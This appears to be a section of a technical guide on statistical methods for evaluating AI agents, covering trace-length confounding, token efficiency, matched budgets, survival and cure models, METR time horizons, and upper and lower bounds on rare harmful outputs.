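The total effect of an intervention includes any effect it has through trace length. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step and takes 40 steps, so 33% of runs include a violation. A new prompt halves the number of steps but raises the chance per step to 1.5%, so 26% of runs include a violation. The total effect is a fall of 7 percentage points, although the risk per step has risen by half.

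The person deploying the agent with this prompt needs to know the total effect. The effect at equal length helps predict what would happen if the prompt were used on longer jobs. At 40 steps, 45% of runs with the new prompt would include a violation if the risk per step stayed at 1.5%.

It is tempting to estimate the effect at equal length by adding trace length to a regression, or by comparing only traces of similar length. This can introduce bias, because length is partly a result of the intervention. In the following example, a brevity prompt halves every trace and has no effect on accuracy:

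| Task | Accuracy with either prompt | Baseline tokens | Brief tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Medium | 80% | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Hard | 50% | 12,000 | 6,000 |

Among traces of 3,000 tokens, the baseline scores 95% and the brief version 80%, because the baseline traces all come from easy tasks and the brief ones from medium tasks. At 6,000 tokens, the baseline scores 80% and the brief version 50%. Comparing traces of equal length therefore makes a harmless prompt look very damaging.

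Comparing runs within each task removes differences in task difficulty, but runs of the same task also vary in length for reasons that affect correctness. A run may be long because the model made an early mistake and had to recover. If an intervention shortens traces, a run under it that still reaches the same length may have met even more trouble. Adjusting for length gives the right answer only if the evaluator has measured everything that affects both length and correctness.

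It is safer for the evaluator to set the length directly. One method is to make both versions answer after the same number of tokens, but this measures forced answers rather than the model's usual behaviour. Another is to run both versions under the same series of caps, which equalises the maximum length but not the actual length, and so gives the total effect at each cap.

Adjusting for length is reasonable when the question is about prediction rather than cause. In Althoubi's data, a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted which of Qwen3-8B's answers on MATH-500 were wrong. The count's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a right and a wrong answer in the correct order, was 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, so the count was useful only as a stand-in for length.

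### Efficiency on solved tasks

Studies of token efficiency often count only the tokens from successful runs. McFadyen and colleagues did this when comparing successive models. They included a task for a given model only if it solved the task in at least two independent runs. On these tasks, newer models needed significantly fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, but there was no significant change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

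McFadyen and colleagues warn that this measure may understate the gains, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. Suppose an old model solves ten tasks using 1 million tokens each. A new model solves the same ten using 500,000 tokens each, and another ten using 3 million each. The new model averages 1.75 million tokens per solved task, so it looks less efficient even though it uses half as many tokens on every task that both can solve.

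To check for this, they repeated the analysis on tasks that all models had solved. The improvements on the same four benchmarks were similar, so the change in the set of tasks doesn't seem to explain the main result. Estimates of how efficiency gains varied with task difficulty were less stable.

The check keeps the set of tasks the same but still leaves out failed runs of those tasks. Suppose the cap is 5 million tokens, and that in five runs of one task an old model would need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens, while a new model would need 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 million.

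| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mean tokens in solved runs | 2.3M | 2.8M |
| Mean tokens in all runs, up to the cap | 3.4M | 2.8M |
| Successes per million tokens | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The old model looks more efficient on solved runs because the cap removed its two slowest runs. This bias probably affects real comparisons too, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench.

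The last row of the table uses the definition in *Beyond Accuracy*. With $S_i = 1$ if run $i$ succeeds and $T_i$ for the tokens it uses, efficiency per thousand tokens is

$$\hat E = 1000 \cdot \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

The sums cover all runs, so the tokens used in failed runs count too. *Beyond Accuracy* rejects averaging $S_i/T_i$ over runs because that average gives too much weight to short, lucky successes. One correct answer after 100 tokens would count as much as 100 correct answers after 10,000 tokens each.

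Counting failed runs as well as successful ones can reveal large reductions in token use that come from failing less often. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared two models on 303 game tasks with 25 runs each. The larger model scored higher on 270 tasks and used a mean of 596,000 tokens per episode, compared with 2.15 million for the smaller one. They suggest that the weaker model spent longer repeating unproductive actions. A comparison of only successful episodes could miss those extra tokens.

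### Matched budgets

Comparing versions at the same budget shows which one does better for a user with that budget, but only if the budgets are equal in practice. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports that its method can outperform Gemini 3.1 Pro under matched budgets for reasoning length. Its trained Qwen3-8B averaged 68.3% over four benchmarks, compared with 54.4% for Gemini. But the trained model had a cap of 8,192 tokens and averaged 3,276 on AIME. In the same table, two other large models averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME and scored zero, which suggests that a cap of 2,048 stopped all their runs. Gemini averaged 2,020 tokens and scored 10%, so it probably had the same cap, a quarter of the trained model's.

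A matched budget can also cover several attempts. Chen and colleagues replayed their 16 responses per question in the original order until a shared token budget ran out, and counted a question as solved if any complete response was correct. With 8,192 tokens per question, the old method had no finished response on 38.4% of questions, and the new one had none on 36.0%. With 65,536 tokens, the replay ran out of saved responses on over a third of questions, so it could no longer show the full benefit of shorter responses.

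Evaluators can check whether a cap still limits either version by raising it and comparing results task by task. When Verma raised a cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens, 197 of 512 answers improved and none got worse. In another test, raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens improved none of 1,319 answers and made one worse. If a larger cap still helps one version but not the other, the result of the comparison will depend on the cap.

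The effect of one setting can also depend on another. Creus Castanyer and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol in the survival game Craftax, using two sets of supporting software. Scores levelled off near 11% of the maximum reward with the basic software, but rose to 15.8% at maximum effort with software that kept an organised memory. The two scores were almost equal at high effort, so a test at that setting alone would have missed most of the difference. Each score is an average of five episodes, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

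### Hazard ratios after an intervention

A hazard ratio pooled over a whole benchmark can be hard to interpret. Suppose an intervention doubles the hazard of finishing on every task at every step, in the earlier mix where half the tasks have a hazard of 10% per step and half have 1%. The pooled hazard ratio starts at 2 but falls to 1.2 by step 11 and 1.1 by step 21. It falls because the intervention finishes the quick tasks sooner, so its remaining runs include a larger share of slow tasks than the baseline's do. This is selection on completion again. Estimating the ratio within tasks avoids most of the problem here.

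### When the curves cross

*DiffAdapt*, by Liu and colleagues, contains a clear example of success curves that cross. The method predicts how difficult each question is and chooses a prompt, temperature and token limit to suit it. Liu and colleagues applied it to an early version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared the result with the fully trained version on MATH-500.

| Share of full budget | Accuracy, DiffAdapt | Accuracy, full training | Mean tokens, DiffAdapt | Mean tokens, full training |
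|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 64.4% | 55.6% | 851 | 1,039 |
| 50.0% | 67.6% | 63.3% | 954 | 1,460 |
| 72.2% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 973 | 1,775 |
| 100% | 68.3% | 73.5% | 1,003 | 2,020 |

DiffAdapt leads by 8.8 points at the smallest budget and trails by 5.2 at the largest. The curves cross at about two thirds of the full budget. DiffAdapt limits questions it classifies as easy to 40% of the budget and those it classifies as hard to 50%, which may be one reason its curve flattens.

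The mean token counts are restricted means (RMSTs, the average length when each trace is counted only up to the cap). The difference between the versions grows from 188 tokens at the smallest budget to 1,017 at the largest. This difference measures only token use, so a model that quickly gave wrong answers would do well on it. To include correctness, the evaluator can treat a correct answer as the event and count every wrong answer as using the full budget. The difference in restricted means is then the area between the two success curves.

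That area can hide a point where the two curves cross. If we draw straight lines between the points in the table, DiffAdapt is 0.8 points ahead on average from one third of the budget to the full budget. If DiffAdapt then stayed 5.2 points behind, extending the range to about 111% of the budget would erase that lead. Which method scores higher therefore depends on the upper limit, which should be based on how people will use the model.

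If users have different budgets, the evaluator can weight the difference between the curves by how common each budget is:

$$\sum_b w(b)\,\big[Q_1(b) - Q_0(b)\big],$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_0$ are the success curves with and without the intervention and the weights $w(b)$ add up to 1. If half of users had a third of the full budget and half had all of it, DiffAdapt would be ahead by (8.8 − 5.2)/2 = 1.8 points. A developer who can choose a version for each user would do better still by using DiffAdapt below the crossing and the fully trained model above it. The position of the crossing is itself an estimate, and resampling whole tasks gives an interval for it. Within that interval, the data don't show which version is better.

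## Estimating what lies beyond the budget

The comparison between DiffAdapt and the fully trained model depended on the assumption that the 5.2-point gap between them would persist beyond the full budget. No run exceeded that budget, so the data could not confirm the assumption. Every forecast of success beyond a cap needs a similar assumption, as does every forecast of harm in runs longer than those tested.

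With a cap of $b$ steps, the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under a given model) contains no hazard from after step $b$. A run that has the event at step $t$ contributes $S(t-1)\,h(t)$, and a run that the cap stops contributes $S(b)$. Two models that agree up to the cap therefore fit the data equally well, even if every remaining run finishes at step $b+1$ in one and none ever finishes in the other. More runs under the same cap won't distinguish them.

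### What a parametric model adds

A parametric model describes the whole survival curve with a few numbers, so the early part of the curve determines the late part. The exponential model has one number, a constant hazard $\lambda$:

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The estimate of $\lambda$ is the number of events divided by the total exposure. Six of the ten invented runs finished, and the total exposure was 55 thousand tokens, so the estimate is 0.109 per thousand tokens.

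The Weibull model, introduced earlier for accelerated failure times, has a scale $s$ and a shape $k$:

$$S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^k\}.$$

As before, the hazard falls if the shape $k$ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The best fit to the ten runs has $k = 1.59$ and $s = 8.2$ thousand tokens.

The two models' fits to these runs do not differ significantly (likelihood-ratio test, p = 0.23). But with a cap of 20 thousand tokens, the exponential model predicts that 11% of runs would be unfinished, while the Weibull predicts 2%. Both models also imply that every run finishes eventually, which is wrong for a run stuck in a loop.

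### Tasks that no budget solves

A cure model allows for cases that never have the event. The name comes from medicine, where some patients never relapse. If the event is a correct answer, the "cured" tasks are the ones the agent would never solve. With $\pi$ for their share and $S_u(t)$ for the survival function of the other tasks,

$$S(t) = \pi + (1 - \pi)\,S_u(t).$$

The success curve then levels off at $1 - \pi$ instead of 100%.

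Capped data often can't show whether such a share exists. The table compares two hypothetical agents, both tested with a cap of 10 million tokens. The first would eventually solve every task, and its time to success follows a Weibull distribution with shape 0.5. The second would never solve 40% of tasks, and its time to success on the rest follows a Weibull distribution with shape 0.65.

| Tokens | Success, all tasks solvable | Success, 40% never solved |
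|---|---|---|
| 1M | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| 2.5M | 29.3% | 30.9% |
| 5M | 38.7% | 40.8% |
| 10M (cap) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20M | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| 100M | 88.8% | 60.0% |

Up to the cap, the rows differ by about 2 points at most, so distinguishing the agents would probably take thousands of runs. The gap grows to 6 points at twice the cap and 29 points at ten times. Extending the second agent's last doubling as a straight line on a logarithmic scale would forecast 81% at 100 million tokens, but the true value is 60%.

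A cure share is credible only if the success curve has stayed flat for a long stretch while many runs were still going. Even then it can mislead. UK AISI reports that no model it tested completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens. A cure model fitted to runs of 10 million tokens would have estimated the share of runs that never complete it at 100%.

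### A half-life for AI agents

The best-known dispute about extrapolating agent performance concerns the length of tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed METR's results on 170 tasks and proposed that an agent has a constant hazard of failing per minute of human task time. Its 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is then a half-life, and its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

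$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

This would happen if a task were a chain of subtasks and the agent had to get every one right. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. This check is fairly weak because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. METR (2026) notes that a two-parameter curve can't give fully independent estimates of the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons.

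A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so it would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but the observed rate was above 20%.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape significantly below 1 for every model. This convinced Ord that agents' hazard probably falls as a task goes on. A better fit alone would not have shown this, because a Weibull includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well. The shape was about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. The human value gives a success rate of about 22% at 12 hours, in line with the observed figure.

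The table shows how much the choice of curve matters. The last column is for a log-logistic curve, the type METR uses, with the same slope at the 50% horizon as the Weibull.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99.3% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 93% | 87% | 90% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 16% | 21% |
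| 16 times the horizon | 0.002% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

A falling hazard therefore means better results on long tasks and worse results on short ones. The Weibull and log-logistic curves are close between 0.1 and 4 times the horizon, but differ by a factor of eight at 16 times the horizon.

The data don't settle whether to use the log-logistic or the Weibull. Hamilton found that the log-logistic fitted slightly better, while Ord slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible before looking at the data. The fitted Weibull's horizon at 99% reliability is a twentieth as long as the fitted log-logistic's. Ord concludes that horizons at this level are very uncertain, which matters because much useful work needs 99% reliability.

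### Pass or fail at a single length

METR's data contain less information about when agents fail than the word "hazard" suggests. Each task has one length, and each run records only whether the agent passed. Let $T$ be the point, in human time, at which the agent would fail. A pass on a task of length $t$ means $T > t$, and a failure means $T \le t$. Statisticians call this current-status data. A medical study produces the same kind of data when it tests each person once for an infection, because the test doesn't show when the infection began.

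A pass contributes $S(t)$ to the likelihood and a failure contributes $1 - S(t)$. There is no risk set, because nobody observes a run partway through. The fitted shape comes entirely from comparing different tasks, so a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall. Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, and the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53. A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore doesn't rule out a constant hazard within every task.

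The human clock is another possible explanation. Suppose the tokens an agent needs grow as human time to the power 0.7, the lower end of UK AISI's estimate, and the agent has a constant hazard $c$ per token. A task of $H$ human hours then takes $aH^{0.7}$ tokens, and the chance of success is

$$S(H) = \exp\{-c\,a\,H^{0.7}\}.$$

This is a Weibull distribution with shape 0.7 in human time, although the hazard per token is constant. The argument is only suggestive, because the exponent describes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, not a typical run.

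The explanation matters for deciding whether to restart an agent halfway through a job, but not for predicting success on new tasks from the same mix within the tested range of lengths. If the hazard falls within a run, restarting returns the agent to its riskiest phase. If the hazard is constant within each task, restarting from correct intermediate work makes no difference, and if it rises, restarting helps.

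In Zhao's chains of calculations, restarting seemed to help. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task starting from the correct intermediate value, its failure rate per block of six steps was 1.4% to 4.6%, about the same as in the first 24 steps of a short task. In practice, someone would first have to verify the intermediate value.

### Horizons near the edge of the data

The choice of curve affects the estimated horizon most when an agent can solve most of the available tasks. METR (2026) tested alternatives to its standard curve on about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Weibull curves and most versions of the logistic curve predicted held-out groups of tasks about equally well, so METR could not choose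 between them on predictive accuracy.

METR also changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted logistic curve, which raises its predictions for long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so results on tasks of a few minutes affected the estimate for tasks of many hours.

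Errors in the human times add more uncertainty. One correction for them lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR is very unsure of the size of this effect. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more, with confidence intervals that often extend a factor of two in both directions.

Forecasts of future models add a second extrapolation, over release dates. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four trend shapes fit METR's data about equally well. The average forecast for reaching a 50% horizon of one month was September 2028 with a linear trend and November 2027 with a quadratic one. A trend that levelled off almost never reached that horizon.

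Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones pull average success down. METR staff replied that their curve already includes this variation, since they fit it to all tasks of each length together. A statistician who works with METR had built a statistical model similar to Moss's, but its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. The two results probably differ in part because the statistical models treated tasks without measured human times differently.

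### Harms that no run has shown

If a harm never occurs in testing, the estimated rate is zero, but the data still give an upper bound. Let $p$ be the probability of the harm per run. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If no event occurs in 300 runs of 200 steps, the upper bound on its probability is about 1% per run. This bound applies only to runs of 200 steps, and extending it to longer runs requires an assumption about the hazard after step 200, because no test run went past that step.

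Suppose the hazard stays constant. The 300 runs cover 60,000 steps, so the upper bound on the hazard is about 3/60,000, or 0.005% per step. A run of 2,000 steps would then have a probability of harm of up to

$$1 - 0.05^{2000/60000} = 9.5\%.$$

With a Weibull of known shape, the cumulative hazard at ten times the length is $10^k$ times as large:

| Assumed shape | Upper bound for 2,000 steps |
|---|---|
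| 0.7 (falling hazard) | 4.9% |
| 1 (constant) | 9.5% |
| 1.5 (rising) | 27% |
| 2 (rising in proportion to length) | 63% |

Because no events occurred, the data provide no basis for choosing a row. With no assumption about later steps, the upper bound for 2,000 steps is 100%.

The bound also assumes that runs are independent and that the detector catches every event. If the 300 runs were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the task entirely determined whether the harm occurred, the bound for 200 steps would be 9.5% instead of 1%. If the detector missed a fifth of events, a bound of 1% would become 1.25%. Showing that a harm occurs in fewer than one in a million runs would take about three million runs with no events.

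One way to learn more from fewer tests is to measure how close each test came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful output, even when the sampled answers were harmless. They converted each probability $p$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is close to a straight line at the high end:

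$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + c.$$

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the riskiest query in a much larger set.

The main tests covered requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the sampled queries, was too low in 72% of cases.

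But the misses could be very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% come from the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. It extrapolates over the number of queries, so it doesn't show how risk grows within a longer run.

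### Lower bounds for individual prompts

Davidov and colleagues use a lower bound instead of extrapolating. Let $T$ be the number of responses to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one, and let $L$ be their lower bound on $T$, which should hold for a share $1 - \alpha$ of prompts. The method has three steps.

First, they train a model on separate prompts to predict quantiles of $T$. For a prompt $X$, let $\hat q_\tau(X)$ be the number of responses within which the model predicts an unsafe one will appear with probability $\tau$. These predictions can be badly wrong.

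Second, they test the predictions on new prompts, using caps that they assign themselves. They select prompt $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and generate no responses for unselected prompts. For a selected prompt, the cap on responses is a high predicted quantile or a maximum $M$, whichever is smaller, and testing stops early if an unsafe response appears. To get the most precision from a fixed total budget, they make $\pi_i$ inversely proportional to the square root of the planned number of responses, up to a limit of 1. Below that limit, a prompt with four times as many planned responses has half the chance of selection.

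Third, they estimate how often each candidate bound is too high. Every selected prompt gets the weight $1/\pi_i$. With $n$ prompts in this step, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat\alpha(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \text{ selected}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}\,\mathbf{1}\big(T_i < \hat q_\tau(X_i)\big).$$

They then choose the largest $\tau$ for which this rate is at most the target $\alpha$ at that level and every lower one. These are inverse-probability-of-censoring weights, which the researchers don't have to estimate because they set the probabilities themselves. The caps depend only on the prompts, so the censoring is independent of $T$ given the prompt.

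The result is a guarantee for any model and any quality of prediction. If no weight exceeds $\gamma$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the data used to set the bounds, the share of new prompts with $T \ge L$ is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2 + 5}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

The guarantee holds only if the new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones. Responses to the same prompt can depend on each other, so the guarantee can cover an attacker who adapts each attempt to the previous one.

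In a simulation with 100,000 prompts, the full method stayed close to its target of 90% at every budget. A simpler version with random caps unrelated to the prompt fell well short at small budgets and was too cautious at large ones.

The main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B completed the second half of each sentence, and an automatic classifier labelled the completions as toxic or safe. The experiment took about 30 million responses. Uncalibrated predictions gave bounds that were lower than necessary. The full method's coverage again stayed close to 90%, and its bounds rose as the budget grew. This coverage was higher than the 85.6% that the formula guarantees with about 19,900 calibration prompts, weights of at most 2 and $\delta = 0.05$.

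The maximum $M$ limits what the method can certify. It equals $\gamma$ times the average number of responses allowed per prompt, so with $\gamma = 2$ and an average of 100, no bound can exceed 200. A higher $\gamma$ allows higher bounds but makes them less stable. The method cannot certify a prompt as safe for a million responses without some sampling on that scale.

The 90% is also an average over all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold among prompts selected for their high bounds, the ones a developer would most like to treat as safe. The classifier's labels stand in for human judgement, so its mistakes also affect the bounds. For severe harms, a bound that fails for one prompt in ten is probably too weak on its own.

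### Forecasting success from cheap runs

Success is easier to forecast than rare harm in one respect, because raising the cap can increase the success rate by at most the share of runs still going at the old cap. If most runs on a benchmark end before the cap, forecasting its success rate takes little extrapolation.

This limit fails if the agent adapts to its budget, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the aircraft design task. No analysis of the four-hour runs could have predicted its gain from an eight-hour budget.

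When many runs are unfinished at the budget limit, the usual shortcut is to assume that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points. *When Agents Slow Down*, by Liu and colleagues, found that gains per tenfold increase eventually shrank, so a straight line through the steepest part would give too high a forecast. Forecasts can also be too low, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and a correction learned from older models would be too small for the next one.

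UK AISI lists how to estimate high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and is developing methods to do so. It also plans to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising.

Until such methods exist, a forecast one doubling beyond the cap seems reasonable if several models that fit the data agree on it. A forecast at ten times the cap depends mostly on the choice of model. Evaluators can test their own method by hiding all data past a quarter of the budget, forecasting success at the full budget and comparing the forecast with the real result. A close match is encouraging but doesn't prove that the method will work for the next fourfold increase.

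A few long runs are usually more useful than a better-fitting curve. Running a random tenth of the tasks with ten times the cap uses no more tokens than running every task to the original cap. With 500 tasks, that gives 50 long runs and a standard error of at most 7 percentage points for the success rate. That would be enough to distinguish the two invented agents in the cure-model example, whose success rates at 100 million tokens differ by 29 points.
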